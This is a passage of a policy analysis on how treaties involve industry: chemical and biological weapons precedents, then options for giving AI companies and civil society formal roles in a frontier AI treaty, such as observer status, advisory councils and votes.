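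Biden had addressed several of these points in his opening statement, before Forbes spoke. He said that soap makers and similar firms, which only used common chemicals, had no duties under the treaty, and that it exempted whole industries, including brewing. In his written statement, he added that the government would need a warrant if a firm refused to admit inspectors. The claim about small firms was also weaker than it sounded, because the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 260 members were typically small businesses, supported ratification, and the main small business federation said it expected its members to be unaffected.

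Frederick Webber, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, was probably the treaty's most useful witness. He said that his industry had started with many of the critics' worries and had then tested the rules repeatedly, which a diplomat could not have said with the same authority. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. One of its conditions barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad.

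Industry support did not guarantee that the government would carry out the treaty promptly. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that the United States was in breach because it was late in declaring its industrial sites. In June 1999, the head of the chemical weapons organisation expected only "a token rate" of industry inspections for the rest of the year, although his inspectors could have managed two or three a week.

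### Why an industry would support its own regulation

One explanation is that chemical companies wanted to repair their public image after Agent Orange and Bhopal. Helping to ban a hated weapon was a relatively cheap way to look responsible, and a better reputation could save money in the long run. ICCA gives a similar but more flattering account, in which its support was a natural extension of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme on safety and the environment. Concern about reputation helps to explain why the industry supported a treaty, but not why it waited until October 1987, almost three years after Bhopal. Progress in the talks that year better explains the timing.

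Fear of trade restrictions is another explanation. The convention limits trade in some chemicals with states that stay outside it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that American chemical trade worth $500 million to $600 million a year would be at risk if the Senate rejected the treaty. This was a strong argument in 1997, when the treaty was about to enter into force with or without the United States, but it is a less convincing explanation for 1987, when the treaty was still a draft and the United States was one of its main sponsors.

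For a negotiator, the most important explanation for the industry's support is its influence over the text. A company can accept a rule more easily if it knows what the rule will cost and has had the worst parts removed. But the industry announced its support before it had won most of its changes, so influence probably did more to maintain that support than to create it. The small manufacturers' support does not fit Rumsfeld's suspicion that big firms like regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals, though he may have been partly right.

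Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, attributes the chemical weapons treaty above all to political change in the Soviet Union. Without that change, there would have been no agreement on inspections for the companies to improve. Their help probably mattered more for the quality of the rules and for ratification than for whether a treaty was possible. In 1990, Bernauer predicted that talks with industry might help ratification by removing sources of opposition in national parliaments before the treaty reached them.

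### The drug industry and the biological weapons protocol

In 1995, the parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add the verification system the convention lacked. The protocol was to have three main parts: annual declarations by facilities that could make biological weapons, investigations when one state accused another of cheating, and routine visits to declared sites.

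*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) sets out the industry's position. Members of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) wrote it with members of the Federation of American Scientists, which favoured stronger verification. PhRMA accepted declarations and investigations but rejected routine visits, because it thought they put trade secrets and companies' reputations at risk for too little benefit.

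The two sides agreed on several safeguards to include in American law. Companies would help prepare the declarations about their own sites, and the government could not submit them without the companies' approval. Companies could also comment on proposed inspectors. The manager of a private site, rather than the government, would decide what inspectors could see, within the limits of the constitution and national security. That last safeguard would have given a lot of power to the person with the most to hide, so an AI treaty should not copy it.

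PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization had both supported ratification of the chemical treaty, including its inspections, in 1997. Roger Majak of the US Commerce Department explained to Congress in September 2000 why the new plan worried them more. In a chemical plant, the secret is often a particular catalyst or technique, which the company can keep from inspectors fairly easily. In a biological plant, it may be in the genes of a living organism, and anyone who leaves with a sample can grow more. Inspectors cannot compare what goes into a plant with what comes out, because microbes multiply. A plant can also sterilise its equipment within hours, so inspectors might well miss a real weapons programme. They might also cast suspicion on an innocent company. Chemical firms had a reason to support a treaty because it might improve their bad reputation, but drug firms had a good reputation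 that an inspection could damage.

The US government's handling of the industry made things worse. Seachrist, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld Today, described a quarrel in the late 1990s over "clarification visits", which a state could request if it had questions about a declaration. On the last day of a summer session, American negotiators presented a paper proposing such visits. On 24 July, PhRMA and two other associations wrote to the national security adviser and other senior officials, asking them to withdraw the paper and offering to help draft an alternative. They heard nothing for six weeks, then the negotiators put the paper forward at the next session.

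That spring, officials had told the associations that clarification visits were needed to defeat a proposal for random visits. The paper did not say that clarification visits would replace random ones, so companies feared they would get both. An industry source said the government had lost the industry's trust, and that companies would now want to declare as little as possible to avoid questions. PhRMA declined to send a witness to a House subcommittee hearing on the protocol in September 2000.

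Practical testing also fell behind. The Defense Department made a trial visit to a vaccine plant in 1995. Congress later required more trials, but in September 2000, less than a year before the talks ended, the department was still planning the first of them. In 2004, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies described how more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers had designed detailed trial inspections for biological sites. The industry evidently had people willing to work on the problem, but by then there was no draft left to improve.

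### Did the industry sink the protocol?

The United States announced its decision in Geneva on 25 July 2001. In his speech, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley gave some weight to the industry's concerns. He said that the draft put confidential business information at risk, and that inspectors might infer secrets even from the layout of a production line.

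But Mahley's main argument was that the protocol would not work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, possibly tens of thousands, and they changed constantly. States would declare an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. He said even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. He also worried about exposing American research on defences against biological weapons, about attempts to dismantle export controls, and about whether the Senate would ratify the protocol. He said no amendment could solve these problems.

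Industry influence is unlikely to be the whole explanation for American policy, though officials may have used technical arguments to cover for an industry with powerful friends. According to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004), the United States blocked negotiations on a verification agreement in 1991, years before the quarrel over clarification visits, on the grounds that verification was not achievable. Ward, who had been deputy head of the American delegation, also describes a struggle inside the US government from 1995 to 2000 between officials who wanted to follow the chemical treaty and officials who thought biology was too different. Policy gradually shifted towards the first group and came to include random visits to declared sites, which was the opposite of what the drug companies wanted and would not have happened if they had controlled American policy.

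Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway, because Russia wanted definitions that could shelter its own suspected weapons programme, and Iran, China and others wanted to weaken export controls. He had been part of the delegation, which gave him some reason to spread the blame. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had just supported the chairman's compromise text as the basis for a final decision. Those states may not have accepted every clause, so both accounts could be true, but the American decision made it impossible to find out whether the talks would have succeeded. UNIDIR's *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022) reports that the convention still had no verification system more than two decades later.

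The drug industry probably added to the case for rejection but did not decide it. It would have had more influence at the next stage. If the Clinton administration had signed a protocol with random visits, the Senate would have had to approve it over the objections of a popular and wealthy industry, and there was no equivalent of Webber to answer them.

### What carries over to AI

Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the companies from the other differences between the talks. The chemical talks benefited from the end of the Cold War and had the support of three presidents from both parties. In 2001, a new administration that distrusted the approach inherited the biological talks. Chemical plants were also easier to inspect than biological ones. AI shares some features with each case.

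| Condition | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the companies' main business | Small | Small, unless an inspection exposed a product | Very large under a halt, and small for incident reporting |
| What a dishonest inspector could steal | Details of a process, which the company can often conceal | An organism that may itself be the product | Model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model |
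| Finding the relevant sites | Feasible, since there were few and they had recognisable equipment | Almost impossible to list them all | Feasible for the largest data centres, but not for everyone who runs a downloaded model |
| The government's own secrets | Limited, since the United States was destroying its stockpile | A large biodefence programme | Military and intelligence uses of AI |

The first row shows the most important difference. A chemical company could give up weapons and still sell almost everything it made, whereas a halt on development would stop a frontier developer's main business. Consulting developers about inspection forms would not make up for that, so negotiators should expect most of them to oppose ratification. The chemical precedent is more useful for a licensing treaty, because developers could still sell their models and would care a great deal about how long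 tests took, who saw the results and whether rivals faced the same rules.

AI is closer to biology on trade secrets, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the product, just as anyone who takes a microbe can grow it. But inspectors can often test a model on the developer's computers without taking a copy, which has no equivalent in a vaccine plant. Engineers can work on protecting trade secrets during inspections, and companies are well placed to help.

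Trade restrictions could also win companies' support. Chemical companies worried about being excluded from trade because so many of their customers would be in member countries. If a large group of countries allowed AI services only from states that had joined the treaty, American developers would have a reason to lobby for ratification. The threat would be much weaker if the group was small, or if its members relied too heavily on American models to carry it out.

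The last row of the table matters because a defence ministry could still oppose a treaty that satisfies every company. The United States had little reason to protect a chemical arsenal it was already destroying, but it had a biodefence programme to protect in 2001, and it would have military AI programmes to protect in any future talks.

### When to involve companies, and in what

Chemical industry associations joined the talks after governments had settled the treaty's aim and had a draft, but about five years before they finished it. That order is worth copying because companies that join before governments have agreed on the treaty's purpose will try to change it, while companies that join after the inspection rules are agreed can only support or oppose them. AI negotiators may have much less time, since Guterres hopes for a framework within a year. They should therefore start informal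 technical workshops on the Pugwash model at once and bring in trade associations as soon as states have agreed on the treaty's aim and scope.

Companies should see drafts of anything they will have to carry out, including definitions, reporting forms, confidentiality rules and visit procedures, before a delegation presents them to other states. They should also get a written answer to their objections, even if the answer is no. The six weeks of silence did more damage than a refusal would have. Negotiators should also show the drafts to small developers, cloud providers and companies that only use AI. Otherwise, a critic like Forbes will tell legislators that the largest companies wrote the treaty for their own benefit, and he may be right. Governments could guard against this by publishing companies' comments with a list of the changes they led to.

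Joint trials should begin while the treaty's text can still change. They should test both how inspections would affect companies and whether inspectors would catch cheating. The chemical industry's trials concentrated on only one of these. A developer would let inspectors check a declared training run, and both sides would then record what secrets the inspectors had learned and what the visit had cost. Meanwhile, a separate group of engineers would try to hide a forbidden training run in the same data centre. If the inspectors missed it, negotiators would know before signing that the draft was too weak. At least some of the inspectors should come from another country, because a company that trusts its own government's officials may react differently to foreign ones.

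Some matters should stay among states. Companies should not help decide what the treaty bans, how many votes it takes to start or stop an inspection, or what happens to a party that cheats. Nor should they see intelligence about suspected violations or a delegation's fallback positions. They can reasonably ask to be able to object to an inspector who has worked for a competitor, but not for a veto over all inspectors. The computing or capability threshold is harder to classify, because companies know most about it and also gain most from a high one. The chemical weapons negotiators accepted advice on thresholds and ended up with rules that covered the important plants and spared most businesses. For AI, companies could submit evidence on where to set the threshold, independent experts could check it, and governments would decide.

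Ratification is probably in trouble if the companies first learn of a proposal from another country's delegation, if no trial has taken place by the time states exchange final drafts, or if the main trade association will not testify in public. If every large developer praises the draft and none can name a burden it would impose, negotiators should check whether the treaty still requires anything of developers. Even industries that support a treaty keep pressing their interests after it enters into force. In 2008, ICCA still expressed strong support for the chemical convention, but argued that routine inspections were meant to build confidence, not to detect violations, and that solving the problems of taking samples was not a high priority.

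## What formal place to give companies: observer, advisory council or vote

Chemical companies helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention through workshops and informal meetings, without a formal place in the negotiations. Such loose arrangements can work while diplomats are writing a treaty. Once treaty bodies start making rules and running inspections, companies will want to know which papers they can see, when they can speak and whether anyone has to answer them. The table lists the main options, from weakest to strongest.

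| Form of participation | What a company can do | Example | Can companies block a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal consultation | Send papers and speak at open events | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No |
| Joint pledge | Help to write a voluntary text and sign it | Paris Call | No, but each can refuse to sign |
| Observer status | Attend meetings and often speak | Meetings on the ozone treaty | No |
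| Paid membership without a vote | Propose and draft technical standards | International Telecommunication Union | Rarely, but they can cause delay |
| Industry council | See drafts and give formal advice | Oxford proposal for a UN panel | No |
| Vote | Vote on the final text | International Labour Organization | Only with allies |

### Informal consultation

According to Tanner and colleagues, the Global Dialogue's first session, in July 2026, was the first international AI forum where every UN member state met alongside companies, civil society and academics. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reports that consultations beginning in January drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups other than governments, including companies, put safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and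 equipment to use AI.

Consultation on this scale takes few resources, and negotiators can learn things from it that they did not expect, such as the companies' interest in safety. Companies also ask to be consulted. In March 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, asked for the Dialogue to hold open calls for written submissions (CCIA 2026).

In an open consultation, nobody has to explain what happened to a submission. At a Geneva event co-organised by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, the four discussion groups agreed that international AI forums had created places to talk but had not shown how outsiders' input affected the results. A large company can get round this by calling a minister it already knows, while a small one can only send in a submission. Open consultation can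 therefore leave the biggest companies as influential as they were before. Negotiators should worry if an important clause changes between drafts and no published submission explains why.

### A pledge signed beside governments

Emmanuel Macron hosted leaders and AI executives on 9 November 2026 to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Sakana AI. It also lists four civil society signatories, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and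 no longer included Sakana AI.

A joint pledge lets a company make a public promise in its own name without a legislature having to approve it first. The developers' firmest promise in the Paris Call is to build ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Their promise to support independent evaluation is much weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that allows no outside testing today could therefore claim to be keeping it.

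The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds little in a country that has none. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the text contains no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch version include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

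In September, by contrast, 22 leaders had asked companies to accept mandatory testing, in a text that no company signed. The companies' involvement may well have softened the November text. But the November signatories were also making promises about their own conduct, and people tend to be more careful about those than about saying what others should do, as the September leaders mostly were.

A pledge also covers only volunteers. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Companies that signed could start sharing reports of serious incidents now, and treaty negotiators could learn from the results. But the pledge could make a treaty less likely if companies start to cite their signatures as a reason to avoid binding rules.

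### Observers and paying members

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting gases, a qualified outside body may send an observer to meetings of the parties unless at least a third of the parties present object, so no single government can keep a company out. The UN climate talks are stricter. They admit only non-profit organisations as non-governmental observers, so companies usually attend through a trade association or as part of a national delegation. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have given industry a standing invitation to address their conference, and ICCA, the chemical industry's international council, spoke at the 2016 session.

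Observers can correct technical mistakes before delegates become attached to them. They also find out early what other governments object to, which helps a company judge whether a rule will be adopted. But delegates who want to bargain frankly will move to a closed room, and observers will hear only the speeches. A company may still have an employee in that room as a member of a national delegation. An AI treaty should therefore require each delegation to publish its members' employers. It also needs closed sessions for suspected violations, and it could exclude an industry from some meetings, as the parties to the tobacco treaty do.

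The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and telecoms standards, goes further and sells companies a place in its technical work. To be a "sector member" of the standards arm, a company needs its home state's approval and normally pays at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year, though small companies and those from poorer countries can pay less. Sector members can propose standards, send engineers to the study groups that draft them and put employees forward to chair a group. Only states vote at the conference that amends the ITU's treaties and elects its leaders. The ITU can approve a purely technical standard without a vote if states and sector members raise no objections, but only states can approve one that affects regulation or policy.

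Companies can have a lot of influence under these rules. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity, works for Broadcom, an American chip company. He complains in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues have organised to use it. Companies that sent staff to every meeting may have written most of a standard by the time states look at it.

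This arrangement would suit the most routine parts of an AI treaty, such as file formats for incident reports. It would be risky for anything that determines whether a company may train or release a model, because the choice of how to run a test can decide who passes. The fee is also a poor idea for an AI treaty. A hundred companies paying the ITU's rate would bring in about 3.2 million francs a year, which is far too little to pay for inspections, and critics could say that companies had bought their way in.

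### A vote for companies

In the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, employers and workers vote on treaties alongside governments. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference. The government chooses the non-government delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. Every delegate votes individually, and a convention needs two thirds of the votes cast to be adopted.

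If an AI treaty with 30 parties copied this rule, governments would have 60 votes, companies 30, and workers or civil society 30. Adopting a new rule would take 80 of the 120 votes. The table assumes that everyone votes and that a government's two delegates vote the same way.

| Who votes against | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 company delegates | 90 | Adopted |
| All company delegates and 5 governments | 80 | Adopted |
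| All company delegates and 6 governments | 78 | Rejected |
| All company and civil society delegates | 60 | Rejected |

Neither companies nor civil society can block a rule alone, but companies can do so with the support of only six of the 30 governments. Governments also lose a good deal of control, because passing a rule takes 80 votes and all 30 of them together have only 60. They would need the other 20 from companies or civil society.

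Abstentions lower the number of votes needed to pass a rule, because the ILO counts only votes for and against. If all the company delegates abstained, 60 of the remaining 90 votes would be enough, so the governments could pass a rule by themselves. However, a vote is void if fewer than half of the delegates attending vote for or against. In 2005, the vote on a convention on work in fishing narrowly missed this quorum after many employers' delegates abstained. The conference adopted a revised version two years later.

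The advantage of the system is that a new convention reaches governments with some support from both employers and workers, which should help with ratification. A member state must put the convention before its legislature, normally within a year, but need not ratify it, even if its own delegates voted for it. Employers' votes therefore help decide the text but cannot bind any state to it. A vote on an AI treaty's computing limit would be much more powerful if the new limit bound every party automatically.

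The ILO's system also relies on every country having employers, whereas very few countries have a frontier AI developer. In a treaty with 30 parties, perhaps two or three of the company delegates would come from countries with leading developers, and the rest would probably represent banks, phone companies and other businesses that use AI. These delegates might give sensible advice, but giving them votes would not win over the developers whose opposition could prevent ratification. If the treaty gave votes to developers instead, a handful of companies from two countries would hold them all.

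It can also be hard to tell whether a delegate is independent of the government. When the United States left the ILO in 1977 (it returned in 1980), one of its complaints was that employers' and workers' delegates from communist countries represented only the state. An American administration could easily say the same about a Chinese AI company, and the Chinese government might say it about an American one.

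Employers can also block the ILO's work without winning a vote. In 2012, they disputed whether its convention on freedom of association protects a right to strike. The dispute kept the committee that reviews states' compliance from agreeing on which cases to examine, so it examined none that year. The ILO's governing body referred the legal question to the International Court of Justice in 2023. An AI treaty would be vulnerable to this kind of pressure in its early years, when it had little authority, so companies should not have a vote in it. It is harder to decide how much influence a non-voting council should have.

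### The Oxford proposal

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) describe an industry council in unusual detail. They wrote the proposal for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, while governments were negotiating the panel. The panel the General Assembly created later that year has no industry council, but a treaty's technical body could use much of the design.

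An expert committee of 15 to 20 people, with no current ties to industry or government, would write an annual report on AI. Four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 experts, would prepare material for it. An elected council of 40 states would approve the report and could change its wording by a two-thirds vote (27 states). Industry and civil society would each have an advisory council. The industry council would include large developers, smaller ones, companies that build products on other companies' models, and companies that only use AI.

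Each advisory council would meet at least three times a year and comment on a working draft of the report. Morse and colleagues think companies may share more if they meet the experts regularly. That is plausible, because an engineer who expects to see the same people in four months has some reason not to mislead them. But a company would still hold back anything that might prompt a stricter rule, so the committee could not rely on the council as its only source of information.

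An advisory council could also add footnotes to the final report, but only if its members agreed unanimously, whereas any state on the 40-member council could add a footnote of dissent by itself. Requiring unanimity stops a few large developers from presenting their own opinion as the view of the industry, but it also lets any one company block a footnote.

Suppose the expert committee's draft recommended letting governments block the release of a dangerous model. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public positions of five American companies.

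| Company | Position on review before release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency should be able to test models and block a release |
| Microsoft | A regulator should license models, and data centres used for training (a 2023 position) |
| OpenAI | A stronger government testing centre, with no stated view on whether it could halt a release |
| Google | Developers should certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises |
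| Meta | Rejects review before release, but would share partly trained models with the government |

If these five companies sat on the council, Meta could stop a footnote that supported the recommendation, and Anthropic could stop one that opposed it. The report would then contain no industry footnote on one of the most important questions. Even if each of 16 members had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposed footnote, and they decided independently, all 16 would accept it less than one time in five. In practice, companies' interests overlap, so unanimous footnotes would probably be about things they all dislike, such as paperwork and the risk of leaks.

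A treaty body would learn more from its advisory council if any group of, say, four members could publish a comment under their companies' names and other members could publish a reply. The council could still require unanimity for statements on behalf of the whole industry. Legislators would have more to read, but they could see which companies supported each position.

Morse and colleagues would also let up to three people with ties to industry or civil society serve in each working group. Whether those three could block a report depends on the voting rule. Under a two-thirds rule, a group of 15 would need ten votes to approve a report, so the three would need three allies to block it. In a group of 20, approval would take 14 votes, and they would need four allies.

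The proposal does not apply that rule inside the working groups, which would decide by consensus. It lists a two-thirds vote on their reports as a procedure of the expert committee, which would have no members with current industry ties. Under a strict consensus rule, one company employee could hold up a working group's report. Morse and colleagues reduce this risk by asking the groups to include every credible position, so that members who disagree can have their objections recorded instead of blocking the text. That may not satisfy a company that wants a finding removed. A treaty should let working groups fall back on a two-thirds vote if they cannot agree by a deadline.

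### One forum for everyone

The EU chose a mixed advisory body for its AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* describes a forum of 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants in industry, academia and civil society. They serve two-year terms, which can be renewed once. Five public agencies and standards organisations are permanent members.

The forum's membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, small and larger companies, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains. The forum meets at least twice a year, elects two co-chairs and publishes an annual report. It writes opinions when the Commission or the board of national regulators asks for them, and the Commission must also consult it when preparing requests for technical standards. The Act does not oblige the Commission to reply to the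 forum's advice.

In a mixed forum, companies have to defend their claims in front of people who may know better. If a developer says an audit would take six months, an academic who has done one can reply that it took three weeks. With separate councils, the treaty body might hear these claims months apart, with no chance to question both speakers together.

But balance is hard to achieve, or even to measure. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, counted 36 organisations registered as non-profit among the forum's 174 members, about a fifth. The centre has a stake in this dispute, since one of its staff sits on the forum. Its count is also an imperfect guide to balance, because many trade associations are non-profit and a university professor with no commercial interest may not appear among the 36. An AI treaty should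 define "commercial" before anyone applies for a seat, and consider who pays an organisation as well as how it is registered.

Delays in setting up the forum did more obvious damage. ECNL reports that selection ended nine months after applications closed, so the forum missed the chance to advise on guidelines about prohibited and high-risk AI in the first half of 2026. The Commission announced the members on 1 June. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they adopted rules of procedure only at their second meeting, on 16 November. By then, the Commission had been enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models for more than three months.

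At the same meeting, the members elected as co-chairs Laura Lázaro Cabrera, from a digital rights group, to represent non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes, from a small Portuguese AI company, to represent commercial ones. Having a co-chair from each side is a sensible way to stop either from controlling the agenda. Choosing the commercial co-chair from a small company also keeps the post away from the largest developers, who have plenty of other ways to reach the Commission.

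### The chemical industry's coordination group

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a less formal arrangement. *Partner*, by the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), describes a Chemical Industry Coordination Group under a steering committee that ICCA runs jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's permanent body. Industry representatives also contribute expertise to some of the OPCW's subsidiary bodies. ICCA considers the chemical industry a partner of the inspectors as well as subject to their inspections.

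This arrangement costs little and puts inspectors in touch with people who understand chemical plants. In its 2016 speech, ICCA offered to help the OPCW with the chemistry of chlorine, which attackers had used as a weapon in Syria, and said it had found an industry security expert to give advice. ICCA also requires its members to support the convention, so national associations that join cannot openly campaign against it while ICCA advises the body that runs it.

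But ICCA used the same speech to argue for a narrower OPCW. It said that the convention's link to the OPCW's work on chemical safety and security "should be made clearer", and that some of this work implied that the industry was unsafe. Its point about duplication was reasonable, since other international bodies also deal with chemical safety, but an adviser was still telling an inspectorate which subjects to leave alone. An AI developer might similarly accept inspections for one risk, such as help with biological weapons, and object whenever inspectors asked about another. ICCA at least objected in front of the parties. If companies objected only in private meetings with the secretariat, governments might never learn why a programme had shrunk.

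An AI treaty could not simply copy this group, which relies on an association that speaks for much of its industry worldwide. The nearest equivalent in AI, the Frontier Model Forum, began in 2023 with four American companies, and a Chinese government would be unlikely to accept it as the industry's representative. The treaty could try to gather support with an entry condition like ICCA's. But if it had required companies to sign the Paris Call, Google and Meta would have been outside the council, where their lobbyists could do the most harm to ratification. A promise to supply accurate information would be a better condition, because a company can keep it while opposing a rule.

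Separate councils for companies and civil society seem to suit an AI treaty best. Companies can discuss technical problems in detail, and civil society does not have to compete with them for seats. The two councils should meet jointly at least once a year to discuss the claims they disagree on. A large mixed forum would take too long to set up in a treaty's first years, and a group run by industry associations would leave too much to the companies.

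### What companies want from a formal role

*Tech at the Table*, a September 2026 study by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, examined how companies could take part in international AI governance. A plurality of the 32 private-sector respondents to its survey thought stronger mandatory accountability would improve results for their own organisations and for the public, contrary to the common assumption that business always opposes binding rules.

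The finding deserves some caution because, as the paper acknowledges, the sample cannot show what the private sector as a whole thinks. With three possible answers, a plurality could be as few as 12 of the 32 respondents. People who answer a survey on AI governance may be more interested in the subject than most executives. It is also much easier to call accountability useful in general than to support a particular rule that will cost the company money. Still, the survey gives negotiators a reason to ask individual companies what they would accept before assuming that all of them will fight.

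The Center on International Cooperation's earlier paper, *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, rejects the idea of a unified private sector. The centre's later study proposes three principles for a formal role: role-based participation, independently assessable reporting and structural accountability. In an AI treaty, role-based participation could mean that a cloud provider advises on access to data centres because it runs them, but has no automatic place in a discussion of biological risks. Independently assessable reporting would require a company that said it had tested a model to give enough detail for somebody else to check. Structural accountability would mean deciding in advance what consequences, such as losing its seat, a company would face for misleading the treaty body. These principles would have helped with the Paris Call, whose text does not state how anyone would check the developers'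 promises or what would happen if they broke them.

### Who should sit on the council

An industry council needs to be large enough to represent the main types of company but small enough to discuss a draft properly. Sixteen seats would be reasonable.

| Type of company | Seats | What it can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 4 | Knowledge of the most capable models and how to test them |
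| Smaller developers, including makers of downloadable models | 3 | Warnings about rules that only a large company can afford |
| Cloud and data-centre companies | 3 | Practical advice on inspections |
| Chip makers | 2 | Sales records and built-in monitoring |
| Businesses that use AI | 4 | Experience of failures after release |

The treaty should also cap the seats that companies from one country can hold. If seats were allocated by each country's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, American companies would have 12 of the 16 and Chinese companies two, and China would have little reason to trust the council's advice. A limit of five seats for each country, including at most two of the frontier seats, would leave at least six for companies from other countries. American developers do know more than their share of seats would suggest, but an advisory council does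 not vote on rules, so a company without a seat could still send in its evidence and would lose very little.

Two-year terms would let more companies take part. Pielemeier and colleagues found five American developers vocal enough to include in their comparison. If those five shared two seats, each could serve within six years, provided no more than one served a second term. Other members could renew once, as in the EU's forum. Companies should send an engineer or a safety specialist who can answer technical questions, since lobbyists already have other ways to reach governments.

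Some companies will have to follow instructions from their governments. The Chinese state holds small "golden shares", which carry special rights, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The American government took a stake of about a tenth in the chip maker Intel in 2025, and it held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Excluding every company with such ties might leave few large ones on the council, so every member should instead have to declare state shareholdings, large government contracts and any official instructions about its work on the council. This will not expose secret instructions, which is another reason not to require unanimity for all comments. Under that rule, a government could block the other 15 companies' comments through one member that follows its instructions.

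### Drafts, secrets and replies

The advisory council should see draft rules while the treaty body can still change them. But a developer that learned of a lower computing limit two months before its rivals could rush to start a large training run. The secretariat should therefore release drafts to everyone at the same time where security allows, and a new limit could cover any run that began after the draft appeared.

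Council members should not see other companies' inspection reports or test results. A company that needs to reveal a trade secret to make its point could send it to the secretariat alone, with a summary for publication. The secretariat should decide whether the claim of secrecy is reasonable, because otherwise companies will be tempted to label anything embarrassing as confidential.

Competition law also limits what rivals may discuss. In the United States, companies can generally lobby a government together for a new rule, but an agreement among themselves to delay their models or buy fewer chips could be illegal. EU law restricts exchanges of commercially sensitive information. This is awkward for an AI treaty because some governments may want slower development. Any decision to slow development should come from governments. The council should have a written agenda and a competition lawyer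 present, and members should not discuss prices, release dates or planned spending on chips. If the treaty body needs that information, each company can send it to the secretariat separately.

The council should publish its advice within a fixed period, such as 30 days, and the treaty body should have to reply in writing within another 30. The reply could be short and could reject the advice, but it should give a reason. American regulators follow a stricter rule, since courts can strike down a regulation if the agency ignored significant comments. An AI treaty should not go that far, because companies could tie up new safety rules in litigation. It would be enough for the parties to see at the next review which advice went unanswered.

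If the council missed its deadline, the treaty body should go ahead without it. A council that repeatedly asked for more time, or submitted the same objections to every draft, would help companies that wanted delay more than it would help anyone trying to write a workable rule. In an emergency, the treaty body should act first and consult the council afterwards, since a forbidden training run could finish in hours.

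States should appoint the council's first members soon after signing the treaty, before it enters into force. They could do this through a preparatory commission, the temporary body that sets up an organisation before its treaty takes effect. The council could then comment on the first testing rules and inspection forms while legislatures were still deciding whether to ratify. Companies would know more about what the treaty would cost them, and legislators could read the published advice and replies before voting. If the treaty body started choosing members only after entry into force, it could repeat the EU's mistake and write its most important rules before the council had met.

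## Giving civil society access and a watchdog role

An advisory council, like the one in the Oxford proposal, would let campaign groups, trade unions and professional bodies give their views regularly. Negotiators would still have to decide which groups can attend the treaty's other meetings, whether anyone must respond to what they say there, and what a group can do if it finds evidence of cheating. Many governments will want to limit those rights.

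### Who gets in, and who can object

The United Nations has the best-known accreditation system. Article 71 of the UN Charter lets its Economic and Social Council consult non-governmental organisations, and a 1996 resolution sets the terms. An applicant must normally have existed for two years, have a constitution and accountable leaders, and disclose where its money comes from. Successful applicants receive one of three kinds of "consultative status".

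| Status | Type of group | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| General | Large international groups that work on most of the council's subjects | Attend, speak, submit statements of up to 2,000 words and propose agenda items |
| Special | Groups with expertise in a few of those subjects | Attend, speak and submit statements of up to 500 words |
| Roster | Groups that can contribute occasionally | Attend meetings in their field, and speak or write when invited |

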